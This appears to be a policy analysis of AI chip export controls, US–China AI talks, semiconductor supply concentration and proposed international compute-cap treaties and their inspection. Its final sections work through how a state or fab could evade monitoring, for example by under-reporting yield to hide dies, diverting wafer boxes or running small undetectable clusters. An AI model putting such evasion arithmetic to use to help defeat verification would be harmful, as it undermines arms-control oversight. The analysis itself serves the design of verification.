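| Date | Earlier position | New position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Licences for advanced chips worldwide | Rule not enforced | Looser |
| November 2025 | Entity List covers companies at least half owned by listed firms | Rule suspended | Looser |
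| January 2026 | Presumption of refusal for the H200 in China | Case-by-case review | Looser |
| July 2026 | UAE in two restricted groups | UAE in a favoured group | Looser |
| November 2026 | Selling computing capacity outside export controls | Licence above a limit | Tighter |

Including the new licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil would bring the total to six. Those licences restored part of what the administration had abandoned in May 2025, but only for five countries. The total excludes private letters to companies and decisions on individual licences, so the true number may be higher.

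Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend behind these changes, in which controls on advanced computing have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022. Both administrations kept the policy of restricting China's access to the best chips, so a partner could reasonably have relied on that policy, but not on the rules that implemented it. A Southeast Asian data centre that bought chips in 2025 to rent to Chinese customers could have followed the bureau's published advice and still have needed a licence by February 2027.

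The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security change export rules without advance notice, public comment or a delay before the changes take effect. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, and the comment period ran afterwards. An agreement that depended on such rules could lose American support just as quickly. Congress can make a control harder to reverse by putting it into a statute.

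### Three bills in Congress

On 4 December Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, and the White House could still seek changes. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three chip bills had a good chance of becoming law.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The two accounts may reflect different drafts. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips, which would give the November rule the statutory basis it may lack. The White House contributed the remote-access provisions, according to The Korea Times'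 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, although it had not endorsed the three bills.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to track their location or monitor inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can locate processors for government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software would stop a determined smuggler.

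The MATCH Act would give American officials a set period to negotiate controls on chipmaking machines with allied governments. After that, the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign toolmakers directly, ending the usual US exemption for Dutch and Japanese companies. If the Dutch government did not adopt the American restrictions, the United States would apply them to ASML anyway.

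Dutch objections concern both sovereignty and money. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese fabs. The version that leaders cleared would let them do so with American permission. This concession to toolmakers would also give Washington a say over whether existing Chinese fabs keep running.

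Beijing has repeatedly accused the bills' supporters of turning trade and technology into weapons. It has little reason to expect a friendlier Congress in 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker of the House in January, supports the chip restrictions. The bills have sponsors in both parties, so if passed they would probably outlast a change of president better than the licensing rules of the previous two years, although a later Congress could repeal them.

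### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, by the American research group ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate 2026 text about wider access to AI rather than supply chains, had 35.

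Signatories of the Pax Silica declaration say they will cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. They aim to depend less on vulnerable suppliers, expand production in trusted countries and encourage investment. When the European Union joined in June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) described the commitment as working with partners to advance AI and supply-chain security.

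The declaration is not binding, and Elcano's analysis found that it created no new policies or legal instruments. If an earthquake stopped TSMC's fabs, the declaration would not oblige South Korea to reserve any of Samsung's output for the other signatories. The analysis suggests that the partners might later build shared reserves or a form of supply insurance. Either would help more in a shortage than adding another signatory. Taiwan, the group's most important chip producer, was only a guest when the analysis was written, so it had not signed the declaration.

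Joining requires little of a government, which helps to explain the rapid growth in membership, but it has brought little protection from US restrictions. In November 2026 the United States required licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and made it harder for chip designers in Israel to use foreign foundries. Both countries were founding signatories and had signed less than a year earlier.

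Washington has also sought mineral supplies through smaller groups of countries. On 17 November 2026 Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila and promoted deals to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In September 2026 the White House published the outcomes of a summit between Trump and Xi. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term does not imply that the dialogue is about AI beyond human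 ability.

The White House did not define "incident" or say what either government would have to tell the other. A channel like this could still help if an AI system caused damage across a border and each side needed to know whether the other had intended it. The channel would not require either government to stop training a model or disclose how many chips it has.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, days after the United States released its remote-compute rule. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which decisions the leaders meant or whether they understood the promise in the same way.

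Trump's public remarks suggest he is unlikely to accept a shared limit. According to VOA, he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". The dialogue and the incident channel are compatible with that position because neither restricts what American companies may build.

The published commitments on AI do not mention chips, but the Chinese commerce ministry had already accused Washington of breaking the leaders' consensus by restricting remote compute. As with the secret US–Japan letter of 1986, Washington and Beijing could each describe an unpublished understanding in their own way, and outsiders had no text to check either version against.

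## The firms and governments that control supply at the end of 2026

In 2026 TSMC earned almost three-quarters of the world's foundry revenue. It made most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, though it had one fab in production in Arizona and was equipping a second. Two South Korean companies sold more than 80 percent of the world's HBM, and ASML was still the only seller of EUV machines.

### Foundry shares and what they leave out

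TSMC had 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 64.4 percent in 2024 and 69.9 percent in 2025. Samsung had 12.4 percent in early 2023, according to *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Counterpoint Research, which measures the market slightly differently, puts TSMC at 75 percent, Samsung at 6 percent and SMIC at 5 percent for the third quarter of 2026.

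The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) turns such shares into a single measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists the ten largest foundries, whose shares give

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² + 2.3² + (4 × 0.8²) ≈ 5,354

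TSMC alone contributes about 5,256 points to the foundry market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The smaller foundries outside the top ten could add about three more. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. The table compares foundries with two memory markets, using revenue shares from *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) and *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (The Korea Times, 2026).

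| Market | Largest shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 5,354 | 1.9 |
| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 3,913 | 2.6 |
| All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | 2,807 | 3.6 |

Foundry figures count only work done for customers, so they leave out memory makers and the processors that Intel makes for itself. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, describes a wider market that also includes companies like Intel, packaging, testing and mask-making. Zeng expects TSMC's share of this wider market to reach 44 percent in 2026.

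The 72.5 percent figure is probably too low for AI chips, because foundry revenue also includes older chips for cars, screens and power supplies, which many companies can make. *All-In on AI*, an analysis by the American think tank Stimson Center, estimates that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors that AI needs.

### Advanced processors

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei told investors it now takes five to seven years to develop a node, build the capacity and reach high volume. TSMC gains if potential competitors believe this, but its own experience in Arizona supports the estimate. The company announced its first fab there in 2020 and reached high-volume production in late 2024. It needed more than four years even though it already ran the process in Taiwan.

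Samsung and Intel could build on their existing 2nm-class processes. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had products from these processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Their difficulty is volume. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter was $40.2 billion. About two-thirds of it, roughly $26.5 billion, came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. That is eight times the revenue of Samsung's whole foundry business.

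Zeng reports that Samsung has a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla and an order for one of Nvidia's AI processors. Counterpoint Research still considers Samsung's 2nm yield the main obstacle to winning more orders. Intel uses its most advanced process, 18A, mainly for its own processors, and some American companies are evaluating a later version. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state funding, plans to mass-produce 2nm chips in 2027 but has never made chips in volume.

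A customer might need one to two years to move a finished TSMC design to Samsung or Intel. Replacing TSMC's whole output would probably take five to ten years, because the other companies would need many more fabs and the engineers to run them. TSMC could replace the advanced chips that Samsung or Intel makes for outside customers much sooner, because there are so few of them.

### Memory and packaging

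Memory suppliers can quickly lose orders to each other. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21 to 33 percent in one quarter as it shipped more of its latest products, while SK Hynix's fell from 64 to 50 percent over a year. SK Hynix told investors that rivals could not soon copy its advantages. It still has a strong position with Nvidia, the most important buyer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) attributes that share to industry sources. The orders are for HBM4, the newest generation.

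Buyers can shift orders to other suppliers only while those suppliers have spare capacity. If SK Hynix stopped, Samsung and Micron would have to double their HBM output. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* reports that memory demand already exceeds what the three companies can supply. Samsung and Micron could convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, leaving less memory for phones and computers, but fully replacing SK Hynix's output would probably take two to three years. If Micron stopped, the two Korean companies would need to raise their HBM output by a little over a fifth, which they might manage in about a year.

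Packaging should be easier to replace than processor manufacturing. TSMC plans to spend 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 investment budget on advanced processes, and 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing and mask-making combined. Even so, TSMC can't meet demand for its CoWoS packaging. It is aiming for 125,000 wafers a month and sends some of the work to ASE, another Taiwanese company, so that work stays in Taiwan. Replacing that capacity elsewhere might take two or three years, and until then a processor made in Arizona may still have to cross the Pacific to be packaged before anyone can use it. According to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona would let American customers buy chips made and packaged in the United States.

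### Machines, materials and design

ASML's EUV machines would probably take the longest to replace. ASML needed eighteen years to get from its decision to concentrate on EUV to the first sale of chips made with it. A newcomer would know that the method works, which ASML did not, but would still need a decade or more. ASML depends on Zeiss, a German optics company that is the only one making mirrors for EUV machines. If either company stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep using the machines they own. Output would stop growing at first, then fall as machines broke down.

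American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell much of the other equipment, along with Japan's Tokyo Electron. Many of these machines have more than one supplier, so a fab could switch to another supplier's machine within a year or two, including the time to retest its process. The machines that coat wafers for EUV, and the resist they apply, come mostly from Japan and would take longer to replace.

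The supply of gases and metals can fail for reasons unrelated to chips. Fabs need helium, and Qatar produced 34 percent of the world's supply until the war in Iran forced it to stop in early 2026. TSMC's wafer shipments still grew in the second quarter. Chinese refining may be harder to do without than Qatari helium. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, and that Japan has spent fifteen years trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. TSMC has begun asking toolmakers about equipment with fewer rare-earth parts, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

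Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips but is easier to replace than its suppliers. AMD, Broadcom and Google also design them, and TSMC makes chips for all three. If Nvidia withdrew, TSMC could give Nvidia's production slots to the others. Developers would have to adapt their software and data centres, which might take one to three years. All four designers would lose most of their supply if TSMC withdrew.

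### What each government can do, and what it wants

The United States has the widest reach. Its foreign direct product rule covers fabs that use American technology, its companies design most AI chips, and it can tax imports. Taiwanese companies can avoid some American tariffs only by investing in production in the United States. The Trump administration wants domestic fabs to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwanese officials have said that moving 40 percent of the island's chip capacity to the United States is impossible, though that would be a larger undertaking than meeting the administration's target.

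In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised them another $250 billion in credit.

Taiwan controls the fabs and wants American help if China attacks. Many Taiwanese hope that the world's need for their chips gives other countries a reason to protect them, an idea known as the silicon shield. Each fab that TSMC builds abroad could weaken that reason. The Stimson Center finds that American pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, but also argues that joint investment could tie American interests more closely to Taiwan.

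The Netherlands can refuse export licences for ASML's machines, and Germany could do the same for Zeiss's optics. The European Union also wants to make more chips itself. The Dutch government's *All EU countries join Semicon Coalition to secure technological leadership* describes a Dutch-led declaration on chips that all 27 member states had signed by September 2025. They asked for a second EU Chips Act, with faster project approvals and more investment, and for partnerships that protect "European strategic autonomy". Protecting that autonomy could bring them into conflict with Washington, especially if Washington imposes controls on ASML without Dutch consent.

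Japan is strong in chipmaking materials and machines, and its government is paying to bring advanced fabs back. South Korea leads in memory chips, but Samsung and SK Hynix also own memory plants in China, so Seoul risks losing both customers and factories if it joins a strict denial agreement.

China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium and is an important market for chips and chipmaking tools, but its three largest foundries earn only about 8.5 percent of world foundry revenue. Beijing wants to develop an industry that doesn't need foreign technology, and to have access to that technology until then.

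### How Taiwan could take part

About a dozen states recognise Taiwan, but the United States and the EU countries do not. Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, and China opposes any treaty that treats it as a state. Taiwan has joined some economic bodies that don't describe it as a state. It entered the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China, and its chip industry belongs to the World Semiconductor Council under the name Chinese Taipei. A chip agreement open to customs territories or industries could admit Taiwan in the same way.

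If China is not a party, the United States and Taiwan can negotiate separate bilateral documents through their unofficial representative offices. Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, but it issued a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 supporting the declaration, and American officials have hinted that Taiwan might sign later. A statement of support is enough here because the declaration is not binding, but an agreement to share chips in a shortage would need a firmer promise, probably written into Taiwanese law or TSMC's contracts.

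A shared ceiling is harder because China would have to accept inspections of Taiwan's fabs without appearing to recognise Taiwan's government. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent. Taiwan lost its membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. In a chip agreement, the United States could likewise take responsibility for Taiwan's compliance, so China would not have to sign anything with Taiwan. This would work only if both the United States and China cared more about the inspections than about settling Taiwan's status. China might instead demand to sign on Taiwan's behalf, which Taiwan would almost certainly refuse.

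### What a conflict would do to supply

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. An invasion could destroy the fabs, and a blockade could halt production without damaging them. Fabs need constant power, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. They also need foreign chemicals and spare parts, and regular visits from toolmakers' engineers. Wei has already raised concerns about whether Taiwan's power supply can keep up with TSMC's expansion, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC accelerates second Arizona fab production to 2027 amid US demand*.

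If Taiwan's output stopped, the world would lose about nine-tenths of its new advanced processors, but existing data centres would keep running. The first effect would be a sudden end to growth in computing capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that data centres hold 100 units of compute and would normally add 60 and retire 10 over the next year. Without Taiwan they would add only 6, so the total would slip to 96 instead of growing to 150. Phones, cars and ordinary computers would run short at the same time.

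In a long stoppage, American AI companies would lose more new chips than Chinese companies would, because TSMC no longer makes advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Chinese fabs might keep producing if they had enough tools and materials. This weakens the idea that the silicon shield deters Beijing, although China's electronics industry would still lose many Taiwanese components. The shield depends more on whether the United States would intervene to protect its own supply.

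If China captured TSMC's fabs, it would be unlikely to keep TSMC working, because it would lose the foreign toolmakers' support and probably many of TSMC's staff. An agreement to deny chips to China could therefore survive an invasion of Taiwan, but an agreement to secure supply would fail for years.

### How far production has moved

New fabs outside Taiwan could reduce this risk, but most of the announced capacity does not yet exist. The table's Intel entry comes from SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The dates for Terafab, a chipmaking project that Elon Musk is developing through Tesla and SpaceX, are Musk's own, as reported by Observer.

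| Site | Output by December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4nm chips in volume since late 2024 | 3nm chips in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A processors, mainly its own, since October 2025 | Winning outside customers |
| Terafab, Texas | None | Test chip in mid-2027, volume in the second half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto (Japan) | Less advanced chips since the end of 2024 | 3nm chips, with no firm date |
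| Rapidus, Hokkaido (Japan) | Prototypes | 2nm mass production, planned for 2027 |
| TSMC, Dresden (Germany) | None | Car and industrial chips, on a schedule that depends on demand |

Only the two Arizona sites make advanced processors in volume. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives a rare output figure, which covers only Apple's orders. If each chip measures about 100 square millimetres, a wafer yields roughly 600 working chips, so Apple's order needs about 14,000 wafers a month. The fab also serves other customers, so its total output is higher. By comparison, TSMC's target for 3nm production across all its sites is 165,000 wafers a month.

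Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that TSMC's third Arizona fab should receive its machines in September 2027 and that workers are preparing the site of the fourth. In December 2026 TSMC scheduled the start of work on a fifth phase, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). Its planned investment in Arizona now totals $265 billion. Wei has also sent teams to look at sites in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab. He wants TSMC to operate any shared factory, but Musk wants Terafab to run its own.

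Subsidies cover only a small part of the cost. The US government has awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona, less than 3 percent of what the company plans to spend there. TSMC's American customers have pressed for local capacity, and tariffs give the company another reason to build there. TSMC can also afford the higher costs, since it expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin of about 66 percent by two to four percentage points over the next several years.

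Intel needed more help, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of its shares, paying largely with grants it had already promised. The stake gives Washington a financial interest in an American alternative to TSMC, but Intel still needs outside customers to fill its fabs.

Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which relies on Taiwan's Commercial Times, forecasts that fabs outside Taiwan could provide about 20 percent of TSMC's capacity by 2028, and that American fabs could provide about 30 percent of its capacity at 2nm and below by 2030. The forecast predates the latest $100 billion for Arizona, so the American share could be higher in the early 2030s. But in October 2026 TSMC was developing 13 chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas. If the 2030 forecast is right, a blockade of Taiwan would still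 stop up to 70 percent of TSMC's most advanced production.

### Necessary parties for each aim

The table below applies the necessary-party test to an agreement that starts in 2027 and lasts about five years. Small suppliers matter more for denial than for securing supply. For example, the partners could probably manage without Micron's HBM after a difficult year. But if Micron sold all its HBM to Chinese companies, they could equip many AI processors with it.

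Governments can stop a company such as ASML from exporting, so a denial agreement depends mainly on the governments in the second column, though foundries still have to detect customers who lie. An agreement to secure supply needs more from the companies, because a government cannot order a second company to build a machine like ASML's next year. The table does not count the European Union separately because its member states issue the export licences.

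| Party | Government with authority over it | Securing supply | Denying it to China | Shared ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung, SK Hynix | South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Micron, Intel | United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rapidus | Japan | No | Not yet | Not yet |
| ASML, Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American toolmakers | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
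| Japanese makers of resist and coating machines | Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| SMIC, Huawei, CXMT | China | No | No | Yes |
| United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands, Germany | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | – | Yes, unless the others stockpile minerals | No | Yes |

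## Proposed agreements to limit computing power, and how they would be checked

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. The detailed drafts of a shared limit on computing power come from researchers outside government. Two of these drafts would ban training above the same amount of compute, but they differ over which countries must join and how much inspection those countries must accept. A limit would be of little use to the United States or China if neither could tell whether the other was complying.

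### The 2023 draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed two limits on the compute used to develop an AI system. Member states would ban any system above 10²⁴ operations, civilian or military. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show that it followed safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved.

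The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so a country that joined today would have to outlaw software that its companies already run. Few systems were large enough to be covered in 2023, but Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 by mid-2025, and developers have published many of them for anyone to download.

Any state could join, and the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Two countries with no large data centres could bring it into force without limiting anyone's compute. Members would report the size and location of their large concentrations of AI hardware. They would also promise to negotiate rules for outside inspectors and to set up an international agency, but the treaty creates neither. It does not control chip factories. A member could leave with six months' notice.

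### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 keeps the ban at 10²⁴ operations but spells out how to enforce it. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement but would sit on the council only if its existing members admitted them. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

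| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with code and data, approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The limit is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, over ten times the limit. The draft's main economic concession is that companies could keep running existing models. Scher's group would prefer to limit what a system can do, but the draft limits compute because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training.

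To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with computing capacity above that of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and would update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would need approval to move them. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

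The draft also covers chip production, from memory and processor fabrication to final assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap the world's annual output at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but any sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China.

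Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent monitored chips over the internet, unless the members decided to stop that too. If a country inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression if it met the draft's conditions.

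A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. These terms are much stricter than Miotti's six months' notice, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China complying. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards left out of their draft. For example, each side could hold a switch that permanently shut down the other's chips, or both could keep important hardware in third countries.

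Scher's group acknowledges that neither government is worried enough to sign. MIRI's summary describes a gradual route that begins with promises not to use AI against critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, though neither has said it is meant to lead to a ceiling on computing power.

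### A lighter design based on audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold leads to scrutiny instead of an automatic ban. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. Developers that crossed it would have to let public bodies test their models, and accredited private firms could audit the developers' security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report on them, and governments would oversee the supply of chips to check that everyone complied.

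An audit agreement would be easier to sign than a compute ban because it lets companies keep building. It also needs fewer parties at the start, mainly the countries where large developers and cloud companies operate. But audits are useful only if the tests are good, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI study (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes the science of testing models as still in its early stages. An auditor must also confirm that the model under test is the one the company uses. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, an audited company could build the system that a compute ban would have stopped. If the danger is smaller than MIRI believes, the ban would give up a great deal for little benefit.

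### A small core or every country

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because they lead AI development and because a council of two can change the rules quickly. Experience with export controls offers some support for the second reason, since any of COCOM's seventeen members could block a decision, and Russia can block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States and China could also put more pressure on reluctant countries than a large conference could.

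The case for near-universal membership is that AI development could continue wherever the limit on computing power did not apply. Even Scher's group expects that a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the two leaders stopped. A country with no AI companies could still host a data centre for a foreign one. Governments may also be more willing to obey rules they helped to write. Under MIRI's draft, the council can amend the agreement by itself, and its amendments apply to every member.

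A more practical problem with a two-country core is that the United States and China don't control the whole supply chain. Washington could use its foreign direct product rule to compel some foreign chipmakers and toolmakers to cooperate, but China would then depend on the American "long-arm jurisdiction" that it condemns.

A workable agreement would need about seven governments from the start: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. Taiwan would have to take part through an arrangement China could tolerate. Universal membership matters less at first, when few countries have enough chips to exceed the computing limit. It would matter more later if better algorithms allowed smaller clusters to do so.

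### Counting at the factory

Chip factories are the easiest place to start counting because there are few of them. Notes on the draft's production rules, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggest monitoring EUV machines, memory production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips made by the same process because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and many circuits for multiplying matrices.

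Suppose inspectors want to know how many wafers go into a million AI chips, each with two processor dies of 800 square millimetres. A wafer 300 millimetres across has room for 88 such dies by area, but rectangles waste space at a round edge. A common approximation for the number of whole dies, with d for the wafer's diameter and S for the area of a die, is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S) ≈ 88.4 − 23.6 ≈ 64.8

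The wafer therefore holds about 64 whole dies. If 70 percent of them work:

64 × 0.7 = 44.8 working dies, enough for 22.4 chips

1,000,000 / 22.4 ≈ 44,600 wafers a year, or about 3,700 a month

The yield is an assumption, but even at 50 percent, a million chips would need only about 5,200 wafers a month. The other quantities that inspectors would count depend on further assumptions.

| What inspectors count | Amount for a million chips a year | Assumption |
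|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 44,600 | 64 dies a wafer, 70% yield |
| Processor dies | 2 million working, 0.9 million faulty | Two working dies a chip |
| HBM stacks | 8 million | Eight stacks a chip |
| EUV machines | 2 | 20 EUV exposures a wafer, 100 exposures an hour, 600 working hours a month |

By comparison, TSMC is aiming for 165,000 wafers a month on its 3nm process alone. The wafers for a million AI chips would be just over 2 percent of that. Eight million memory stacks is little more than Samsung's estimated shipments to China in the month before the American memory controls took effect.

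A secret fab of this size would be small for the industry, so satellites could not identify it by the size of the building. It would still need EUV machines, or many more DUV machines, and regular deliveries of parts. ASML knows where it has installed its EUV machines and sends engineers to maintain them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements and conclude that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect monitoring of new chips to work with current technology, since a handful of plants make them and governments could halt production if monitoring failed. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be harder to solve than the technical ones.

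A declared fab could cheat more easily, by lying about its yield. Suppose 70 percent of its dies work but it reports 60 percent. It could then hide 6.4 good dies from each wafer:

2,000,000 dies / 6.4 ≈ 312,500 wafers a year, or about 26,000 a month

A fab that processed 26,000 AI wafers a month could hide enough dies for a million chips without concealing any wafers, by reporting good dies as rejects. Inspectors would therefore have to track the rejected dies as well as the good ones, and watch the rejected ones being destroyed. MIRI's draft requires this for broken chips, and a real agreement would need to extend the rule to dies.

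Small thefts also matter if the ceiling is low. Fabs usually move wafers in boxes of 25, and one box would hold about 1,100 working dies, each roughly the size of the single die in an H100. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in 11.7 days, so one missing box could lead to a breach of the ban.

The thief would still need memory and packaging, so inspectors could check one count against another. If memory makers shipped 8.5 million stacks and packaging plants could account for only 8 million, the missing 500,000 would be enough for 62,500 chips. To hide this, a government would have to falsify records in several countries. China could falsify its domestic records more easily because it has authority over SMIC's fabs, CXMT's memory plants and Huawei's chip designs, so inspectors would need especially good access there. If monitoring proved impossible,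 the notes on the draft suggest banning all new AI chips, which would also mean losing the useful work those chips could do.

### The chips that already exist

Counting new chips doesn't account for those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it had identified housed only 15 percent of the total. Another 1.12 million were in China's share, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could find many more chips than a research group working from public sources, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

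Koopmanschap and Barten consider these chips the weakest point of a limit on computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

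Their timetable reflects this. They expect governments to be monitoring the largest clusters on the first day and those above 1,000 chips by the tenth day, but clusters of sixteen chips only in the second year. The agreement, however, gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above sixteen chips. Countries acting in good faith would probably miss that deadline, which would make them hard to distinguish from countries that were cheating.

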